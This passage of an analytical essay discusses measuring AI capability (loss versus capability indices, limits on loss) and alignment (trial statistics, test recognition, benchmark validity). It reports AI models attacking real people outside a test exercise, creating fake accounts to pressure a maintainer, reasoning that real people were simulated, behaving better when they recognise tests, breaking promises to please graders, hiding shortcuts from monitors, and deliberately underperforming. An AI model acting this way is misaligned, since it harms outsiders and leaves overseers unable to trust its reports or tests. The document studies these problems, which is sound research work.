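Testers can fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by using a shared text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create for all companies. The text would have to be new and secret, since a model that had seen it in training would predict it far too well.

The choice of text may matter less than critics fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main results were much the same with each. This is some evidence that loss reflects something broader than skill at predicting one kind of text, though models from the most advanced companies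 might behave differently.

### The same loss, 15.5 points apart

Kaplan's most important evidence compares OpenAI's losses with values on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points higher on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but their index values are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

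A tie like this could mean that loss is too coarse to separate the models. That makes it harder to explain the result for GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss than o3, by more than a year's progress at the old rate, but scores 12 points lower on the index. The two measures rank these two models in opposite orders, and no rescaling of either measure can change that.

Progress also sped up at different times on the two measures. The index accelerated in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that this acceleration was in OpenAI's models, with none visible in Anthropic's until late 2025. But OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period. According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but the trend did not change on either Epoch AI's index or a similar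 one from METR.

### Is one of the yardsticks wrong?

The index may somewhat exaggerate o1's ability. Benchmarks include many maths and programming tasks, which suit reinforcement learning, so o1 may have improved more on benchmarks than in general. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Pachocki doesn't claim that it does. He acknowledges that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining.

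A more natural explanation is that the two numbers measure different systems. The loss listed for o1 is that of its base model, before reinforcement learning. The index value is for the finished system, which works through a problem at length before answering. If o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, or have very similar ones, their losses should be equal. Both numbers can be right, just as two chess players can be equally good with one second per move while one is much better with an hour per move, having learned to use the time well.

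Pachocki's own account fits this, since he notes that written reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR offers a similar explanation for the disagreement in 2026. It hypothesises that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use extra output, and that the balance between the two has changed over time among OpenAI's models.

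General capability could be a single quantity with several causes. GPT-4.5 and o3 seem to support the more radical conclusion that it is not a single quantity, because which of them is more capable depends on whether you care more about prediction or finished work. But a child's height is one quantity even though it depends on both genes and food, and two children with similar genes can grow to different heights. In the same way, a good base model and good reinforcement learning could both contribute to a single general capability that the index measures and loss only partly predicts.

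Ivanov's results fit that picture fairly well. A formula using only a model's loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. The date presumably stands in for improvements made after pretraining. However, the sample is small and covers only 18 months, and predicting the index well doesn't show that the index measures one thing.

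So the gap between GPT-4o and o1 refutes the specific claim that a base model's loss determines the finished system's general capability. It doesn't settle whether general capability exists. For that, it would be more useful to know whether different tests of the finished systems agree.

### What a limit needs from a measure

Pachocki wants to use loss for more than scientific comparison. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

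Unlike a scientific scale, a limit doesn't need equal units. The step from 0.80 to 0.75 can differ in size from the step from 0.75 to 0.70, as long as everything past the limit is riskier than everything before it. The limited quantity doesn't even need to measure general capability. Blood alcohol doesn't measure how well anyone drives, but a legal limit on it works because alcohol reliably makes driving more dangerous.

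OpenAI's case is strongest here. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models whose base versions have lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. If so, loss tracks one of the dangers the limit is meant to address, and the index might track it less well, because models can raise their scores by writing out more reasoning. Developers can also measure loss before they start reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could stop a project before the finished system exists.

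But a limit also has to stop dangerous models. If loss ranks two models in the wrong order, more data may fix that in a scientific study, but under a limit it can mean that a company stops the weaker model and continues with the stronger one. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could already turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers. If Ivanov's results apply to the leading companies, which he does not assume, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

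Existing laws have a similar problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Computing power was once a reasonable stand-in for capability, but better algorithms have weakened the connection.

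### When companies want a worse score

Companies usually want their models to look good, so researchers worry about leaked test questions. But under a limit on loss, a company that wants to continue has a reason to make its model look bad at prediction.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to a token that appears in the text. In a milder version, suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and a company trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. Its average loss rises to about 0.89, close to that of GPT-4, even though it has lost little ability apart from using the letter Z.

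Auditors would notice that trick. Kaplan gives subtler examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or adding pretraining goals besides predicting the next token. Companies might do these things for good reasons, so it is hard to say what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, but they accept that some cases would remain unclear.

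A company can worsen a model's text-prediction loss more easily than it can lower the model's capability index value. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company gives up almost nothing by making it worse. To lower the index value, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This is probably the best argument for using an index, though it doesn't address which measure is closer to general capability. This argument would be weaker if a model deliberately underperformed on the tests.

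Kaplan's other objection is that companies would respond to a cap on loss by using smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic says it has thousands of training environments in which a reward might be faulty. In its automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger base models behaved better, with misconduct scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have lowered its misconduct score.

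Despite all this, Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit on loss, mainly because they think slowing down is urgent and an imperfect rule can be improved. But they worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

The two companies' proposals are closer than the argument over yardsticks suggests. Pachocki's limits already allow for "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could agree to stop at whichever limit they reach first, without converting loss into index points or deciding which of the two really measures general capability.

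They would need someone else to check the numbers, though. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access to unreleased models. According to 机器之心, both companies have committed to having such evaluators.

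## Whether alignment has a magnitude that tests can reach

Pachocki and Kaplan argue about how to measure capability partly because nobody can be sure how a much more capable model will behave. A measure of alignment would address that worry more directly. People already talk as if one exists when they call one model more aligned than another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated a case of serious misconduct by a model in 2026. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people give it. Alignment in this sense comes in degrees because reliability does, but there are several ways to rank models by it.

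### Average conduct, worst conduct and intentions

"More aligned" could mean that a model behaves better on average, that the worst thing it does is less bad, or that its aims are closer to what somebody intends. Suppose two models each do 10,000 programming jobs. Model G exaggerates how thoroughly it tested its code in 200 of them and does nothing worse. Model H exaggerates in only 10, but in one other job it breaks into a stranger's computer to get a file it needs.

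H misbehaves in 0.11% of its jobs and G in 2%, so H has the better average, but G's worst misconduct is less serious. To combine the two measures, someone has to decide how many exaggerations are as bad as one break-in. If a break-in counts as 100 exaggerations, H has the lower total, with 110 points of misconduct against G's 200. If it counts as 1,000, H has 1,010 points and G has the lower total. The ranking depends on the weights, as it does in a composite index of capability.

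The counts don't show whose aims are better, either. If G exaggerates because it misreads its own test results, and H reports accurately only because it expects someone to check, then G's aims are closer to what its users want. H's are closer if G has learned that graders like confident reports and H misunderstood which computers it had permission to use. The results of the 20,000 jobs are consistent with both explanations. The answer also depends on whose intentions count, since a user may want to remove a safety check that the developer wants to keep.

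Voudouris and colleagues point out that evaluators usually report average accuracy on capability benchmarks, but report the worst behavior they find in red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. A successful provocation is good evidence of danger. But red teamers' prompts cover only a tiny and unusual part of the situations a model might meet, so their results don't show how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

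### Why good conduct proves less than a right answer

On the dispositional account, a capability varies with how demanding a task is, and a propensity varies with incentives. Voudouris and colleagues' examples of incentives include whether a harmful request sounds benevolent, whether refusing would seem to disappoint the user, and whether there are signs that someone is watching. The two kinds of disposition are independent. A model may be able to give correct instructions for making a dangerous chemical but never do so, while a weaker model may comply with the request but get the chemistry wrong.

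In principle, an evaluator could measure a propensity in the same way as a capability, by strengthening the incentive step by step and recording how often the model gives in. But there is no unit for the strength of an incentive, as there is for the difficulty of an addition problem, which can be graded by the number of digits. Even ranking incentives is difficult, because one model might lie to please a user but not to finish a task, and another might do the reverse.

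Claims about capability and claims about alignment also require different evidence. A single positive result can show that a model has an ability or a tendency. A model that proves a hard theorem it can't have seen before is able to prove that theorem, and a model that breaks into a stranger's computer has some tendency to do so under some conditions. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the ability or tendency is absent. A developer who advertises a capability needs only a positive result, but one who vouches for a model's conduct needs to show that it won't misbehave in any situation it might meet, which no finite number of trials can establish.

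### What 3,000 clean trials show

A finite number of trials can still limit how often a model misbehaves. Suppose the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

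For small *p*, the natural logarithm of the left side is about −*np*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper confidence limit, meaning a model with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

The table applies this limit to a model that people use a million times a day:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
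|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a thousand failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are exaggerated test reports, but not if they are break-ins. The true rate may also be far below the limit. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass all 3,000 trials 99.7% of the time, so this test can hardly distinguish it from a model that never fails. If the testers do see one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 1,600 failures a day.

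A failure rate can't go below zero, so conduct measured this way has a best possible value. Counting how many times the rate has halved from 100% instead gives a scale with no top. On that scale, 3,000 trials without a failure show that a model is at least about ten halvings up. Showing that it is at least twenty up takes about three million. Each further halving doubles the number of trials needed, so testers can reach only a fairly short part of the scale.

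### When the limit no longer holds

The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people use the model. Suppose all 3,000 trials are short conversations, but 1% of real use consists of long tasks that the model carries out alone. If it misbehaves in a fifth of those tasks, a million uses a day will include 2,000 failures, twice the supposed maximum, even though the statistics are correct for short conversations.

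The trials must also be independent. A tester could reach 3,000 by running 30 prompts 100 times each. If the situation described in the prompt is what matters, this is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the limit is about 10%.

The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 99% of them and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 30 of the 3,000 trials provide information about its ordinary conduct, so the limit is again about 10%, or 100,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, there is no limit. Carnap's condition of an undisturbed test would have to exclude recognition, among other disturbances, and recognition is hard to exclude because a more capable model may be better at it. A larger test doesn't help unless the added trials are harder to recognise.

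Training can have a similar effect even if the model never realizes it is being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

### Do the indicators agree?

If alignment is a single quantity, different tests of it should mostly agree, as capability benchmarks do. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. Agreement among those scores would therefore be weak evidence that alignment is a separate quantity. The correlation would also allow a company to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to.

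An incident in July 2026 led to a more detailed comparison. AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. AISI found out when its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

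Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They either let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

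With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of those 25 runs.

This experiment is close to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend, because it keeps the model fixed and varies one feature of the situation. Mythos 5's stated judgement improves steadily as the evidence accumulates, but its conduct stays the same. An evaluator who only asked the model questions would have concluded that it responded well to the evidence.

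Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven models compared. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A direct question also prompts a model to address the issue, which it may never do while working on a task. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

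Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in something like motivated reasoning. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all the ones they observed were for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that training gave too much reward for finishing tasks, but they don't have the information about training they would need to confirm this.

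### Two tests of the same models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each with a clear target and some outsiders the model had no permission to attack. This table compares the results with the replay of the incident:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Often attacked in the replay despite calling it harmful | Main reason given for stopping in the scenarios |
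|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Yes | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Left out | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Yes | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Yes | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Yes | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Yes | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Yes | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | No | Out of bounds or harmful |

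Mythos 5 does worst on both tests and Opus 5.5 does best, but the results agree less well for the models in between. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 tie at 0% in the scenarios, but GPT-5.5 often attacked in the replay and Opus 5.5 didn't. This could be because the replay puts each model in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, and a model that is unlikely to start an attack may still be quite likely to continue one.

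The last column suggests another reason. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its zero may reflect its ability more than its inclination. In that case, a test of propensity partly measures capability, but with more capable models scoring worse, the opposite of the pattern in *Safetywashing*. Järviniemi and colleagues note that attack rates rose with capability, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If the less capable models mainly lacked the means to attack, making them more capable would make their conduct worse.

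The rates for Claude models fell sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer models also noticed much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

Doubts about whether a situation is real can also push a result the other way. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes nobody will get hurt may attack more readily than it would in real life, so Astra's 32% could be too high. But models may also behave better than usual when they believe someone is grading their conduct, which could make their scores too good. Nobody has a formula that corrects for both effects. Still, Mythos 5's original mistake was to treat real people as simulated, and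 Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend counting bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the situation is a simulation.

Training can also make indicators of alignment diverge. In October 2026, Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement.

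### Finding out whom a model tries to please

Counting bad actions can't show which of two well-behaved models is closer to its developer's intentions. One may do what the developer wants, while the other does whatever it thinks will earn a high score from the grader, the automated process that marks its work in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

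Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The more their choices differ in the direction of the grader preferences described in their documents, the more reward-seeking the model is.

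The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version clearly responds more to what it thinks the grader wants, but how much more depends on the unit. The difference in percentage points is about five times as large, while the odds ratio is more than thirty times as large. The belief about the grader multiplies the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by about 68 in the later one. For their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds ratio, because a difference in percentage points has little room to grow when a rate is near 0% or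 100%.

The most convincing part of the study is that the researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and then tested whether the method could identify whom each model had been trained to please. An earlier version failed because it described the wishes of only one authority at a time, and the models inferred what the others wanted. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style of code, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers fixed this by describing two authorities with conflicting wishes, and the method then identified the right authority in a set of short programming tasks.

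The study also found some agreement between indicators. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 percentage points in response to the grader's supposed wishes, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So cheating and reward-seeking seem to occur together, at least in that model. This is better evidence for a narrower construct, such as a tendency to seek high scores, than for alignment as a whole.

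Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming, because a model may think about graders in those tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also has trouble when a model recognizes a test. In some runs, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It then gave the same answer as an aligned model, but for the reason the test is meant to detect.

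### What Anthropic's evidence could not rule out

A company deciding whether to use a model needs an overall judgement, even without an overall measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the question into claims about different kinds of misalignment. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unknown misalignment affecting a model's conduct across contexts is very unlikely. For severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the more cautious claim that the expected harm is low. The caution is reasonable because ordinary tests should reveal a tendency that affects most situations, but may never reveal one that appears only in rare situations. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their propensities might change suddenly with scale.

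METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. A risk that is low for this reason is weak evidence about how aligned the models are, and it could rise as they become more capable.

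Jurkovic and colleagues also considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The second point is more damaging, because if a badly aligned model would have produced much the same evidence, that evidence can hardly support the claim that a model is well aligned. The review has limits too, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

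Cotra argues that outside investigators should spend less effort on verifying companies' safety claims, which are mostly too imprecise to verify, and more on producing and publishing evidence. Other scientists could then judge whether a test would have revealed the problem it was meant to detect.

### Failures that people can count

Graded measurement works much better for narrow failures. "Tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise" is specific enough to count, and developers can check whether a change to training reduces the count. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is a 200-fold reduction in that behaviour under those conditions, but whether the model is 200 times more aligned is not a definite question that experiments can address. Some or even all of the reduction may come from the model recognising that it is being tested. Further experiments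 can investigate this, for example by removing whatever gives the test away.

Evaluators can also grade how far a model goes. Järviniemi and colleagues divided an attack into stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models often investigated outsiders, so a test that counted only completed attacks would have missed early signs of trouble in some of them. The stages do not quite form a scale, because some models delivered malicious code without first trying to influence the person reviewing it, which was supposed to be an earlier stage.

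Records of real use and of past tests can reveal failures that are too rare for a test of 3,000 trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

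It is hard to decide what to divide the number of incidents by. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The original 141,000, where Anthropic thought internet access was possible, included three incidents, or one in 47,000. In AISI's tests, where Mythos 5 certainly had internet access and a difficult hacking task, it acted outside the exercise in about one run in five. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the models and the definitions of an incident differ. But most of the range probably comes from how often the models had an opportunity and a reason to misbehave, and an evaluator has to specify both before a failure rate means much.

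## What a benchmark report may claim

Most readers see a benchmark score next to a claim such as "the model shows strong mathematical reasoning", and few check how the benchmark's creators chose the questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how those choices are made. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and divided the rest among 29 experts. The experts reviewed 445 papers, each introducing a new benchmark or substantially changing an old one.

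About 78% of the papers define what their benchmark measures, but nearly half of those definitions are contested, including definitions of "harmlessness", a common target of alignment benchmarks. So only about four in ten papers have a widely accepted definition. Builders took all their questions from easily available data for 12% of the benchmarks, and some of their questions for another 27%. Only 16% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

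These percentages are approximate. Most of the papers had only one expert reviewer, and on the 46 papers that had two, the reviewers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies build and use but don't publish at a conference, though model reports often rely on them.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the property, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
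- Measure only that property. If a maths test requires answers in a strict computer format, a model can fail it by formatting badly.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- When reusing an old dataset, report its weaknesses.
- Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions secret.
- Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
- Study the mistakes models make, to see whether they come from lacking the property or from something else.
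- Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the property.

Governments now give similar advice. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define the construct before testing, partly because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" they can make.

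The network and Bean and colleagues both ask evaluators to give an "operational" definition and to consider whether the test measures the intended construct. For Bridgman, the second request would make no sense, because the test would be the construct. Both groups evidently mean something weaker by "operational", a definition precise enough to show which tasks are relevant. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to look elsewhere for help inferring an ability from a score.

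### Networks, arguments and causes

Psychologists have argued about that step since the 1940s. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, contrasted electrical resistance with electrons. A wire's resistance is only a description of how much current a given voltage will produce in it, so if the measurements are right, the statement about resistance is right too. A theory about electrons goes further, and could be false even if every measurement agreed with it. If "mathematical ability" is like resistance, it just summarises how a model does on various problems, but if it is more like an electron, a report can get all the results right and still be wrong about the ability.

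Meehl later developed the idea of construct validity with Lee Cronbach. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) responded to an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what psychologists should check before publishing a test. They proposed the nomological network, in which a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with observations. A test is valid to the extent that its results fit those laws.

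*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) shows how this would work for reasoning. Researchers begin with a theory, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which connects reasoning with narrower tasks like continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. They build a benchmark for each task and define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the results. Then they check how that score correlates with other scores across many models. The theory implies that reasoning scores should correlate positively with working memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores. If the correlations don't fit, they have to change either the benchmarks or the theory.

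In 1989, Samuel Messick proposed a different account of validity, which Michael Kane later refined. They attribute validity to a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test. Anyone making a claim has to list the assumptions that lead from the score to the claim and give evidence for each. A coding score might justify choosing one model over another but not letting either change a bank's software unsupervised.

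Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the simplest. A test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, leaked questions spoil a test because they raise the score without changing the ability.

Freiesleben argues that Borsboom's account sets too high a standard for AI research. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben thinks Messick and Kane's account has the opposite fault, because it offers a lot on how to justify claims but little on what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a theoretical network to support them.

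The network account has a poor record in practice, though. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben expects AI researchers to do better, because giving fifty more tests to the same models is much easier than giving them to the same people.

More tests may not help much in checking predictions that two abilities are unrelated. Scores on most benchmarks rise together as newer models replace older ones, so reasoning and emotional intelligence scores would probably correlate even if both benchmarks were excellent. Freiesleben recommends that researchers usually suspect the benchmark first when theory and data conflict. This is sensible while benchmarks are poor, but researchers who always blame the benchmark will never discover that a theory of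 human abilities is wrong about AI.

### An argument about ImageNet

*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, follows Kane instead. It recommends stating the intended claim, listing the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, looking for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. The main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The question is whether computers had become that much better at recognising images in general.

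When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs, following the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order, as they did on quite different sets of images. ImageNet is a weaker measure than this suggests, because about a fifth of the photographs fit more than one label and the official scoring gave models five guesses per photograph. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full marks. The paper therefore accepts ImageNet as evidence of which models are better at classifying images, but not of their error rates elsewhere.

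This account is the most useful for anyone writing a report because it narrows a claim to one that the evidence supports. It doesn't really compete with the network account, which is one way to supply the theory of reasoning that a claim like "the model reasons well" needs. The claim "the model would solve about 60% of similar problems" needs no such theory.

### Whether a benchmark needs a theory

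Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that every evaluation relies on a theory, usually an unstated one. Even taking a plain average requires assuming that all the questions are equally informative about the capability.

To show that the choice matters, they gave seven small open models eight tasks, with each question phrased in several ways, and analysed the answers using four theories. The first was a simple average, and the second was item response theory. The third treated capability as a checklist of skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a model with both skills gets it wrong only by a slip, and a model missing either gets it right only by luck. The fourth theory also used skills but let some depend on others.

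The average and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the two skill theories differed on why many models were bad at recommending films. Under the checklist, the only possible explanation was weak social reasoning. The fourth theory also included knowledge of the world as a skill. Under it, many of the failures counted as gaps in that knowledge, and the models scored much higher on social reasoning. The same answers could therefore lead one report to say that a model lacks social reasoning and another to say that it lacks general knowledge. Jo and Wilson suggest that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills they think the tasks need, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether other theories give similar results.

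Benchmarks can be defended as engineering tools. A team needs a quick number to tell whether today's version is better than yesterday's, and it can do without a theory of intelligence. History supports this defence. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks "followed no scientific principles" and succeeded anyway. Statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet for everyone to use. Benchmarks still drove much of the progress in AI, and their rankings held up remarkably well.

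Sühr and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models trained on the same data, but deny that this makes them measuring instruments. That seems right, and Hardt argues that even the rankings are now less reliable, because models no longer train on the same data and a worse model may rank higher if its developer prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing.

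Benchmarks also now combine many tasks, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose an evaluator ranks models by their average position on three tasks, and Model J is ahead of Model K because it beats K on two of them. The evaluator then adds two weak models, which finish below both J and K on the first two tasks but between them on the third. J's positions are now first, first and fourth, while K's are second, second and first. K now has the better average, although neither model has changed.

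The engineering reply therefore works for a team that checks whether its rankings predict what it cares about, but it doesn't support a company's use of the same number to tell the public what its model can do.

### Seven kinds of claim

Suppose a model solves 250 of a benchmark's 400 problems, or 62.5%. A report might use that result in any of these ways:

| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
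|---|---|
| It solved 62.5% of these problems | Accurate marking and a description of the test conditions |
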